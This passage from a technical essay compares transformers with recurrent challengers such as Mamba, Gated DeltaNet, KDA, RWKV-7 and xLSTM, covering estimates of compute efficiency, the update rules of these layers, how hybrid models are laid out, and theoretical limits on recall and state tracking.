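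Another problem is that the LSTM in the comparison had no attention, unlike the recurrent translation models that the transformer beat in 2017. The 352× figure therefore combines the benefits of adding attention and removing recurrence. Merity's small LSTM got most of the improvement from a single attention head, but nobody in these studies measured the exponent of a model like his. The result is good evidence that attention matters more as compute grows, but it doesn't show whether a network must give up recurrence to benefit.

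Other evidence on the exponent is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, who found that in speech modelling, transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. They also cite several studies in which changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affected the exponent.

They cite another estimate as broadly consistent with their 77×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the transformer's gain at 20× to 50×, using the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues reported in 2017. The lower figure is the ratio of a convolutional ensemble's compute to the base transformer's. The paper describes this as a result for English–French translation, but the numbers are for English–German. The upper figure compares the big transformer with another ensemble on English–French.

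The support for 77× is weak because both figures compare transformers with compute-heavy ensembles. The same calculation against the single models gives about 3× for German and 6.5× for French. The true savings were somewhat larger, since the transformers also scored higher.

### Improving the transformer

Refinements within the transformer have given smaller gains in experiments. Sanderson and colleagues divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Layer normalisation cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.84 in the smaller model and 1.42 in the larger, and rotary position encoding cut it by 1.87 and 1.35. Combined with FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on a GPU, the two cut it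 by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger.

Sanderson and colleagues class these techniques as compute-independent, yet the benefit nearly halved when the model doubled in size, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also report that two less resource-intensive kinds of attention, which they expected to be compute-dependent, were clearly harmful in the smaller model but nearly neutral in the larger one. Those results are hard to interpret because both kinds finished with a lower loss than the standard larger model but received efficiency scores below 1. They didn't train an LSTM, so these experiments don't test their claim that the transformer's own advantage depends on compute.

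*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), is the most direct comparison of how much models and data contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the much larger and more heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text.

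At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data saved 12.0× in compute (1.51× a year), and six years of better model recipes saved 3.7× (1.24× a year). If the two gains multiplied perfectly, the newest recipe with the newest data would have saved about 44×. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the improvements saved less compute together than their separate gains suggest.

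The benchmarks probably favoured better data. They are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and some of the newer collections keep the text that a classifier predicts will improve a model's performance. The Pile, a collection from around 2020 that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText even though it is larger and more varied. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

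They think the main value of better recipes was in making large training runs possible. Big networks can become unstable during training or run out of memory, and many architectural changes were meant to prevent this. A small experiment captures almost none of this benefit, and it doesn't count savings at inference, such as a smaller KV cache. The 3.7× is therefore a fair measure of efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOPs but may understate what the same changes are worth at 10²⁵.

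Patel and Han tested only transformer recipes. They measured how much developers gained by refining that architecture, so their results provide little evidence of how much developers could gain by replacing it. Including an LSTM in the same grid would have shown whether the choice of architecture mattered more than six years of data work.

### Rare shifts or better data?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that architectural progress is concentrated in rare shifts, separated by long periods of small refinements, and that future progress may also depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. This account is the most favourable to a leapfrog, but it is based on a single shift and on a number that could be several times too high or too low. There is better evidence that the refinements have been small, since their combined effect was in single digits in three separate sets of small experiments.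 If so, a rival with even a steady 5× advantage would match the gains from years of published work on the transformer.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text that covers the tasks they want models to do, and they spend billions of dollars on it. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this the best argument for the view and considers synthetic data and distillation its strongest part. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so distillation can make small models look extremely efficient without helping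 anyone build a model stronger than the larger one. A forum user who had shared Millidge's argument under the same title later called the title an overstatement and put more weight on compute.

Either data or architecture can look like the main source of progress, depending on what researchers measure and when they start. Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. measured loss on a fixed kind of text, which better training data improves only a little. Patel and Han used benchmarks, where the right training data can help a lot. They also started with GPT-2 in 2019, after the biggest architectural change had already happened.

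To fit these findings together, Byrnes counts the transformer as one very large improvement and guesses that all later changes to the core learning method combined have improved compute efficiency by less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He treats other kinds of progress separately. Techniques for handling longer texts were important, but their benefit is hard to express as a compute saving. Engineering for particular chips can help a lot at first, but the gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Better data raises benchmark performance, and methods such as reasoning training have given models new abilities.

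As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. Training a nanochat model to match GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction might come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning methods, 2.5× better engineering and 8× better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

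Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he revised some of his numbers in response to comments. His first estimate for the later improvements was only 3× to 5×. One critic listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the optimiser Muon, which the critic credited with about 2× by itself. One of the paper's researchers replied that they had set out to explain progress only up to 2023, and that they consider several of the newer techniques important. The small total for refinements may therefore be out of date.

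Ho's essay is the most tentative of these accounts. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimate includes reasoning and other post-training, which his 2024 paper left out. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but he doesn't think their algorithms look different enough to explain such a large gain.

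He thinks better data and architectural changes whose benefit depends on scale both played a large part, and that neither clearly accounts for the whole gain. He criticises Gundlach and colleagues for extrapolating so far from small models, and notes that an exponent measured in tiny runs might change at larger scale. He points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An old architectural advantage that grows only with training compute can't explain that improvement, and he considers better data the likelier cause.

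## How do the challengers process a sequence?

Most of the transformer's challengers return to the LSTM's plan of carrying forward a fixed-size memory. This memory is much larger than an LSTM's because it is usually a matrix instead of a vector. The designs came out of different research traditions, but almost all are variations on one short formula. They differ mainly in how a new token changes the information already in the memory.

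### Attention without the softmax

The formula comes from attention itself. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, started from the output that attention computes for token t, which is a weighted average of values:

yₜ = Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ)

The sums run over every token up to t, and for simplicity the formula leaves out the division by √dₖ. The exponential binds each query to each key, so every new query needs a fresh pass through all the old keys. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a product φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), in which a function φ transforms the query and the key separately. The query can then move outside the sum:

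Σᵢ vᵢ(φ(kᵢ)·φ(qₜ)) = (Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ)φ(qₜ)

The sum on the right no longer involves the query, so the layer can keep a running total and add one term per token. Matching the exponential exactly would require vectors of infinite length, so linear attention is a different operation from softmax attention rather than a faster way to compute the same result.

Later designs usually drop the division and treat φ as part of computing the keys and queries. That leaves the basic form of linear attention:

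Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜqₜ

S is the memory. The matrix vₜkₜᵀ contains every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. Multiplying S by a query adds up all the stored values, each in proportion to how well its key matches the query. If the keys are perpendicular and have length one, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored with that key. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 perpendicular keys, which is why such memories have trouble with recall on long texts.

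Without the exponential, the layer is also worse at singling out the best match. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the largest softmax weight from 67% to 87%, so a transformer can learn to focus more sharply by making its scores larger. In linear attention, doubling the scores doubles every contribution, so the proportions stay the same.

### Adding a decay

Plain linear attention never removes anything. By the end of a long document, the memory contains every value from the beginning at full strength, and all of them can leak into the answer to a query. The simplest remedy is to shrink the old memory a little at each step. RetNet, from 2023, multiplies it by a fixed number γ below one:

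Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

With fixed decay, every stored value in a head fades at the same rate, whether or not it is important. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) classifies Lightning Attention, the recurrent layer in Ling 2.5, as a fixed-decay method.

Mamba-2, from 2024, computes the decay from the current token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

This α is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the exponents in scaling laws. It works like the LSTM's forget gate. The model can learn to keep α close to 1 in the middle of an argument and to drop it towards 0 when a new document begins. But each attention-style head applies one α to its whole memory, so it can't fade one item without fading the rest.

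### The state-space route to Mamba

Mamba-2's formula looks like a small edit to linear attention, but its inventors reached it from control theory, where engineers describe a system such as an aircraft by a hidden state that changes continuously under some input. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built on an earlier design called S4, which treats each channel of the input (one entry of the token's vector, followed through the text) as a signal x(t):

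h′(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t)

y(t) = Ch(t)

Here h is the state, h′ is its rate of change, and A, B and C are learned. A determines how the state evolves by itself, B how the input enters it, and C how the layer reads it. Text comes in separate tokens, so the layer has to convert these equations into steps of some length Δ:

hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ, with Ā = exp(ΔA)

B̄ is the corresponding discrete version of B. In S4, none of these quantities depends on the token. Substituting each step into the next gives

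yₜ = CB̄xₜ + CĀB̄xₜ₋₁ + CĀ²B̄xₜ₋₂ + …

In S4, the weight on an earlier input depends only on how far back that input is. This makes the whole calculation a convolution, in which the layer slides one fixed list of weights along the text. Fast convolution algorithms let S4 train in parallel, and it can switch to processing one step at a time when generating text.

Fixed weights work well for audio and other smooth signals but badly for text, where a word's importance depends on what it is. Gu and Dao illustrated the problem with a task called selective copying. The model sees a few coloured tokens scattered at random among filler tokens and has to repeat only the coloured ones. A layer whose weights depend on distance alone can't do this, because the distances change from one example to the next.

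Mamba computes B, C and Δ from each token, and Gu and Dao called the resulting layer "selective". The step length Δ is the easiest of the three to interpret. If A is −1 and B̄ is simply ΔB, as in Mamba's released code, a token with Δ = 0.01 leaves 99% of the old state in place and enters with a weight of 0.01, so the layer practically skips it. Under the same assumptions, a token with Δ = 2 leaves 14% of the old state and enters with a weight of 2. Gu and Dao's paper gave a more exact expression for B̄, and *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) later derived the simpler one as a legitimate approximation.

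Selectivity also brought the state-space layer very close to linear attention. B now determines where a token's information goes in the memory, as a key does, while C acts as the query and x as the value. The main remaining difference was the decay. S4's matrix A had a complicated structure, which Mamba simplified to a separate decay for every entry of the state. Mamba-2 reduced this to a single number per head, which gives the formula above. Lahoti and colleagues say this last step gave up some expressive power for simpler and faster training.

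### The delta rule

Decay doesn't solve the problem of outdated information. Suppose a text gives the price of apples as 2, pears as 5 and plums as 4, and later changes the price of apples to 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each price be a single number and the keys be (1, 0, 0) for apples, (0, 1, 0) for pears and (0, 0, 1) for plums. The memory is then a row of three numbers, and after the first three writes it is (2, 5, 4).

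Plain linear attention adds the new price to the old one. The memory becomes (9, 5, 4), and a query for apples returns 9, which was never their price. If we kept Katharopoulos and colleagues' division, the query would return the average of the two prices, 4.5.

The delta rule first reads what the memory currently holds under the key and then writes only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

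In the example, the layer reads 2 under the key for apples, subtracts it from 7 and adds the remaining 5. The memory becomes (7, 5, 4), and a query for apples returns 7. The number β, which the layer computes from the current token, controls how much of the correction to apply. If β were 0.5, the query would return 4.5, halfway between the old price and the new one.

Real keys overlap, so correcting one stored value usually changes others. If the new price of 7 had come with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), which lies between apples and pears, the delta rule would return exactly 7 for that key, but it would also shift the stored price of pears from 5 to 6.4. Plain linear attention would do much worse, returning 12.2 for the new key and 10.6 for pears.

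Bernard Widrow and colleagues published the rule in 1960. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖². As the layer processes text, it therefore trains a tiny linear model, adjusting S to predict each value from its key. DeltaNet applied the rule to linear attention in 2021.

DeltaNet has the opposite weakness to Mamba-2. It can correct one association precisely, but it has no quick way to clear the memory when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues combined the two mechanisms in Gated DeltaNet:

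Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. When α is 1, the equation is the delta rule with its terms rearranged. When α is near 0, the layer erases the memory and starts again from the current token.

### A separate decay for each channel

Gated DeltaNet still fades everything in a head at the same rate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces the single α with a list of decays, one for each entry of the key:

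Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Diag(αₜ) is a matrix with the decays on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each column of the memory fades at its own rate. The table continues the fruit example. Every decay is 1 until the new price of apples arrives and then takes the value shown, and β is 1 throughout. (Learned gates can get close to 0 and 1 without quite reaching them.)

| Update rule at the last write | Apples | Pears | Plums |
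|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Mamba-2, decay 0.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Delta rule | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Gated DeltaNet, decay 0.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 2 |
| KDA, decays 1, 1 and 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Only KDA can update apples, keep pears and fade plums in one step. The example favors KDA because each fruit has its own entry in the key. In a trained model, most keys spread across many entries, so fading one entry slightly weakens many associations.

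*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) points out that KDA still has the restriction of using the same β to set both how much of the old value to remove and how much of the new one to add. Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design, has separate gates for removing and adding, each with its own number for every channel.

RWKV-7 had already loosened the link in 2025. RWKV is a family of recurrent language models from an open-source project, and its successive versions followed much the same path as the rest of the field. According to Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, version 4 carried vectors, version 5 switched to a matrix with a fixed decay for each channel, and version 6 made those decays depend on the input. Version 7 added a form of the delta rule:

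Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(Diag(wₜ) − κₜ(aₜ ⊙ κₜ)ᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The vector w contains the decays, and a sets how strongly the layer erases in each channel. The layer erases under one key, κ, and writes under another, k, so it can remove information from one place and put new information in another. Peng and colleagues limited each decay to between about 0.55 and 1 to keep training stable, so decay alone can remove at most about 45% of an entry in one step.

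### The LSTM's successor

Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, returned to it with colleagues in *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024). *xLSTM* attributes the original's weakness partly to its small memory and partly to its inability to revise a decision about what to store. In one test, a network scans a list for the vector most similar to a given one and has to return the number attached to it. The network must replace its stored number whenever it finds a closer match, which the LSTM did badly.

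xLSTM's main layer, the mLSTM, swaps the LSTM's vector of cells for a matrix. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives its equations, which in the notation used here are:

Sₜ = fₜSₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

nₜ = fₜnₜ₋₁ + iₜkₜ

yₜ = oₜ ⊙ Sₜqₜ / max(|nₜ·qₜ|, 1)

The forget gate f has the same role as Mamba-2's α. The vector n accumulates the total weight the layer has written under each key, so the division turns a sum of values into a weighted average. The input gate i is an exponential, so it can take any positive value, whereas an ordinary LSTM gate cannot exceed 1.

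This gives xLSTM a different way to replace an outdated value. Suppose the layer stored the old price of apples, 2, with a weight of 1 and writes the new price, 7, with a weight of e³, or about 20. If f stays at 1, a query for apples returns (2 + 20 × 7)/21, or about 6.8, because the old price is still in the memory but the new one outweighs it. The other prices don't change. A third price would need an even larger weight, unless the forget gate had reduced the earlier weights. Exponentials can also grow too large for a chip to represent, so the software keeps a running maximum and rescales the gates by it, as *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025) describes.

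### Mamba-3

Gated DeltaNet and KDA put their extra machinery into correcting what the memory holds. Lahoti and colleagues went back to the state-space equations instead and made three changes to Mamba-2. The first two give this update:

Sₜ = αₜ(Sₜ₋₁ + (1 − λₜ)Δₜvₜ₋₁kₜ₋₁ᵀ)Rₜᵀ + λₜΔₜvₜkₜᵀ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, divides each write between the current token and the previous one. It comes from a more accurate way of converting the continuous equations into discrete steps. This method uses the input at both the start and end of each step, whereas Mamba-2 uses only the input at the end. Most other recurrent layers blend neighbouring tokens with a separate short convolution, which Mamba-3 can do without.

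R is a rotation that depends on the current token. Mamba-2 can only shrink its memory between writes, but Mamba-3 can also rotate it, which helps with some kinds of state tracking. The rotation comes from letting the state contain complex numbers. It adds little computation because the layer can rotate the keys and queries instead of the large matrix. With λ at 1 and no rotation, the formula reduces to Mamba-2's.

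The third change, made in one version of Mamba-3, is to write several key–value pairs per token instead of one, which makes better use of the chip's speed. To generate a token, a recurrent layer has to fetch its whole state from the chip's main memory, but it does very little arithmetic on it. Lahoti and colleagues put this at about 2.5 operations per byte for Mamba, when an Nvidia H100 could do about 295 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. With four pairs, Mamba-3 does up to four times the arithmetic in about the same generation time, although training takes up to twice as long.

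### Why these models train in parallel

In the newer designs, the gates, keys and values depend only on the layer's input at the current position, or at a few neighbouring positions. The layer below has already produced that input for the whole text, so a chip can compute all the gates at once. An LSTM's gates also depend on the layer's own previous output, so they have to be computed one position at a time. The drawback of the newer designs is that a layer's gates can't depend on its own memory, although they can depend on anything that lower layers have passed up.

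The state still has to pass from one token to the next, but here the updates have a useful property. They are linear in S, meaning that each one multiplies the old state by something and adds something else. Take two such updates, with ordinary numbers in place of matrices:

S₁ = a₁S₀ + b₁

S₂ = a₂S₁ + b₂ = (a₂a₁)S₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

In Mamba, two consecutive updates can be merged into a single update of the same form. A chip can merge all neighbouring pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, combining 1,024 updates in ten rounds. Mamba trains using this method, called a scan, and saves time by keeping the large intermediate states in the chip's fastest memory. Two steps of an LSTM don't merge this way because each gate applies a sigmoid function to a value that depends on the previous output.

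Scans make poor use of modern GPUs, which are at their fastest when multiplying large matrices. Most later designs use a chunkwise method instead. For plain linear attention, the software cuts the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens and computes the outputs for each chunk as

Y = QSᵀ + (QKᵀ ⊙ M)V

Q, K and V contain the chunk's queries, keys and values, one row per token, and S is the state at the start of the chunk. The first term uses the state to compute the contribution of earlier chunks. The second is attention without the softmax, restricted to the chunk, and M masks the tokens that come after each query. The software then adds VᵀK to S before processing the next chunk.

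A text of 4,096 tokens needs only 64 sequential steps this way, and about 133,000 comparisons between tokens instead of the 8.4 million that full attention would make. The chunk length is a compromise, because chunks of one token would bring back the step-by-step recurrence, and a single chunk covering the whole text would make the computation quadratic, as in a transformer. Adding a decay only requires multiplying each score inside the chunk by the decays between the two tokens.

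The delta rule is harder to handle because each correction depends on what earlier corrections left in the memory. Within a chunk, the corrections form a set of linear equations in which each unknown depends only on the ones before it. The software can solve these with matrix operations and then proceed as before. Yang and colleagues report that DeltaNet attracted little interest until a 2024 paper worked out this method, three years after the design was published.

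Hardware has influenced the formulas too. RWKV-7 and KDA both belong to a broad class of updates that combine a separate decay for each channel with one correction. Zhang and colleagues kept KDA closer to the original delta rule, using the same key for erasing and writing, because the general form takes substantially more computation. The sLSTM, xLSTM's second layer type, lacks the linear form. It keeps the old LSTM's connections from each output to the next step's gates, so it has to run in sequence. Even with hand-written GPU code, it can take nearly twice as long as the mLSTM.

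### How a hybrid is laid out

Like an attention layer, a recurrent layer of this kind takes in and returns one vector per token. Developers can therefore replace some of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones and leave the rest of the network almost unchanged. Merrill and colleagues did this with Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. They had to reduce the heads from 32 to 30 because Gated DeltaNet uses slightly more parameters per head.

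Three recurrent layers to one attention layer is the most common ratio, although others exist. Raschka describes the layouts of several released models:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 Lightning Attention for every attention layer | |

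Nvidia's two Nemotron models also have 23 and 40 expert layers, which work on each token separately and don't move information between positions.

The share of layers that use full attention largely determines how much memory a hybrid saves. According to Merrill and colleagues, four full-attention layers need 2,048 mebibytes of cache for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while one attention layer and three Gated DeltaNet layers need 515. The single attention layer accounts for more than 99% of that. Zhang and colleagues' claim that Kimi Linear cuts the KV cache by up to 75% rests on essentially the same arithmetic. To save more, a developer has to use fewer attention layers or shrink the cache each one needs. Kimi Linear also compresses the keys and values in its attention layers. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), each of those layers stores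 one vector of 576 numbers per token.

No theory explains why the ratio should be three to one. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, found that this ratio best balanced quality and efficiency in Kimi Linear and kept it for the much larger Kimi K3. Olmo Hybrid's ratio came from its predecessor, Olmo 3, where three of every four layers used sliding-window attention, which reads only the most recent tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers to make Olmo Hybrid.

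The two kinds of layer also differ in how they track word order. Attention treats a text as an unordered collection unless something marks each token's position, which most transformers do with rotary encoding. A recurrent layer tracks order without such markers, since later updates act on the results of earlier ones. Kimi Linear leaves rotary encoding out of its attention layers and relies on KDA for position. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid with rotary encoding, then removed it before training the model to handle longer texts.

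Fixed-size states make it harder to reuse work between requests. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the software can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where the two diverge. A recurrent state summarises the text up to a single position and cannot be rewound, so the software has to save copies along the way. Saving one at every token would make memory grow with length again. For Kimi K3, the serving program vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so the recurrent layers' memory still grows with the length of a conversation, though far more slowly than a KV cache.

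## What does a fixed-size memory lose and gain?

A recurrent layer has to lose some detail on a long enough text, while a transformer has trouble following a long series of changes. Theory and small experiments suggest combining the two kinds of layer, though it is less clear how much this helps on ordinary text.

### Counting states

A recurrent model predicts from its state alone, so if two texts leave it in the same state, it will continue them in the same way. Suppose the state has 8 bits, and so 256 possible values, and the model has to repeat a random three-letter string. There are 17,576 such strings, but the model can give at most 256 different answers, so it must fail on at least 98.5% of the strings.

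*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved the general version. If a model with |S| possible states must copy a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D, its error rate is at least 1 − |S|/D^L. Extra parameters don't lower this bound unless they also enlarge the state.

They also showed that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original, and writes the token that came next. This can fail only if a sequence occurs twice. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance that any eight-letter sequence repeats is below 0.0005%.

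Real models are far from the counting limit. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so a state of only 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens, as Jelassi and colleagues point out. By the same calculation, one recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid could hold more than 500,000. But its keys have 96 dimensions, so each head can store at most 96 associations without interference.

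### Copying and recall in trained models

Because a model may fail to use the memory it has, Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. A smaller LSTM never learned to copy strings of that length. When the researchers trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately. The transformers got worse more gradually, and one with a specially designed position encoding still copied 1,000-letter strings almost perfectly.

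In another test, the models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and report what followed it. Mamba did badly on long strings when it received the short sequence after the string. When it received the short sequence first, Mamba scored perfectly and beat some of the transformers, because it could ignore everything that didn't match. A fixed-size memory is therefore a much smaller handicap when the model receives the question before the text it has to search.

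Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on ordinary text. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, by giving each model a made-up phone book and asking for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models generally predicted their training text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size.

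Text rarely requires a model to copy out a phone number, but it often requires simpler recall. If an article mentions Tim Rice, a model that later sees "Tim" should predict "Rice". In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by training 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They picked out tokens that completed a word pair from earlier in the same text, excluding pairs that were common in the training data because a model could have memorised those. The remaining repeats made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the transformers and the other models.

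Arora and colleagues compared a transformer with an early RWKV model, both with about 360 million parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The transformer's perplexity on the repeats was 1.98, and RWKV's was 3.82. RWKV was slightly ahead on all other tokens, at 10.51 against 10.62, so its disadvantage came entirely from recall.

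Most of the rivals in this study used filters that were fixed after training, so the results don't measure how well newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet recall information. They do show why earlier laboratory tests overestimated the rivals' recall. Those tests typically required only one lookup per text, from a small vocabulary, and the rivals scored perfectly. Real text requires many lookups at unpredictable distances. Arora and colleagues found that adding attention only at repeated word pairs, in fewer than 10% of layers, was enough to beat their transformer on ordinary text, an early sign that a hybrid might need very little attention.

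### Five pieces and a series of swaps

State tracking, by contrast, requires little memory, but the model has to apply updates in the right order. For example, a model might be given five numbered pieces in a row and a long list of instructions such as "swap the first and second", then asked which piece ends up first. It needs to remember only the current arrangement, which is one of 120 possibilities. But it has to apply the swaps in order, because swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the same swaps in reverse.

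Complexity theorists classify such problems by the circuits, or networks of logic gates, that can solve them. Roughly, the class TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. NC¹ lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Five-piece shuffling is among the hardest problems in NC¹ because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, any other problem in the class can be converted into it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and stays within TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as is widely conjectured, no transformer can track the pieces through lists of every length in a single pass.

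Some recurrent models can do better, because they update a state one token at a time. An LSTM, for example, can track any system with a finite number of states. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba are also confined to TC⁰, and found in experiments that Mamba-style models struggle with state tracking. Part of the reason is that Mamba's updates only shrink each entry of the memory separately. Shrinking an entry by a half and then by a third has the same effect in either order, but the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

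These models still have an advantage on simpler problems, such as remembering the latest setting of a switch. For this kind of tracking, *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* gives exact solutions that state-space models can implement but transformers struggle to represent.

### Why negative numbers help

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) found that a small change removes much of the limit. It starts with parity, the problem of deciding whether a text contains an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose a layer multiplies its state by a and adds 1 each time it reads a 1. With a = −1, the state alternates between 1 and 0, which solves the problem. With a = 0.5, it goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, until rounding makes the states for odd and even counts identical.

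An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update stretches or shrinks the memory along some direction. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent model can't solve parity at every length if all its eigenvalues are zero or positive. In the delta rule, the eigenvalue along the key is 1 − β, and β normally lies between 0 and 1. Doubling β lets the eigenvalue go as low as −1.

This also allows the delta rule to perform swaps. Let the memory be (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), one number for each piece, and let the key be (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. The layer writes no new value, so only the removal part of the rule acts:

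S(I − βkkᵀ)

With β at 2, the memory becomes (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), which is the desired swap. With β at 1, the usual maximum, it becomes (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4, 5), because the layer averages the first two pieces, which makes them identical.

One update can perform one swap, but rearranging all five pieces may take four. Grazzi and colleagues proved that models combining several such updates can track any system with a finite number of states. DeltaProduct, a later design, therefore applies several per token. Negative eigenvalues also let Mamba solve parity, but it still can't count modulo three as long as it multiplies each memory entry separately by a real number. Mamba-3's rotations also avoid this limit.

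The change doesn't seem to harm ordinary language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which performed about as well as the original designs. The modified DeltaNet did somewhat better on code and mathematics.

### Problems that need both kinds of layer

Merrill and colleagues, whose Olmo Hybrid uses these negative eigenvalues, asked whether a hybrid could do more than either of its two kinds of layer alone. They devised a problem called state-based recall, in which a program stores a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, and then swaps the variables many times. The answer is the bit at the position that one of the variables now holds.

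A hybrid can track the swaps with recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention, or look up all five bits first and then track the swaps. Merrill and colleagues proved that either order works. A recurrent model can't solve the problem for lists of every length, because the list eventually exceeds its memory. A transformer can't either, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

They proved a broader result for models that receive blank "padding" tokens after the input, which give them more positions at which to compute. Padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, while padded hybrids can solve everything in NC¹. The proof uses a 1986 theorem that any NC¹ problem can be rewritten as a long series of swaps among five objects. The attention layers do the rewriting, and the recurrent layers carry out the swaps. A padded hybrid can therefore evaluate any formula made of ANDs and ORs, which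 a padded transformer can't do if the same conjecture is true.

Merrill and colleagues then trained small four-layer models on three kinds of short program. The table shows the share of correct answers, including results for the hybrid with and without negative eigenvalues.

| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 4 updates | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
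| State tracking, 128 updates | 23% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
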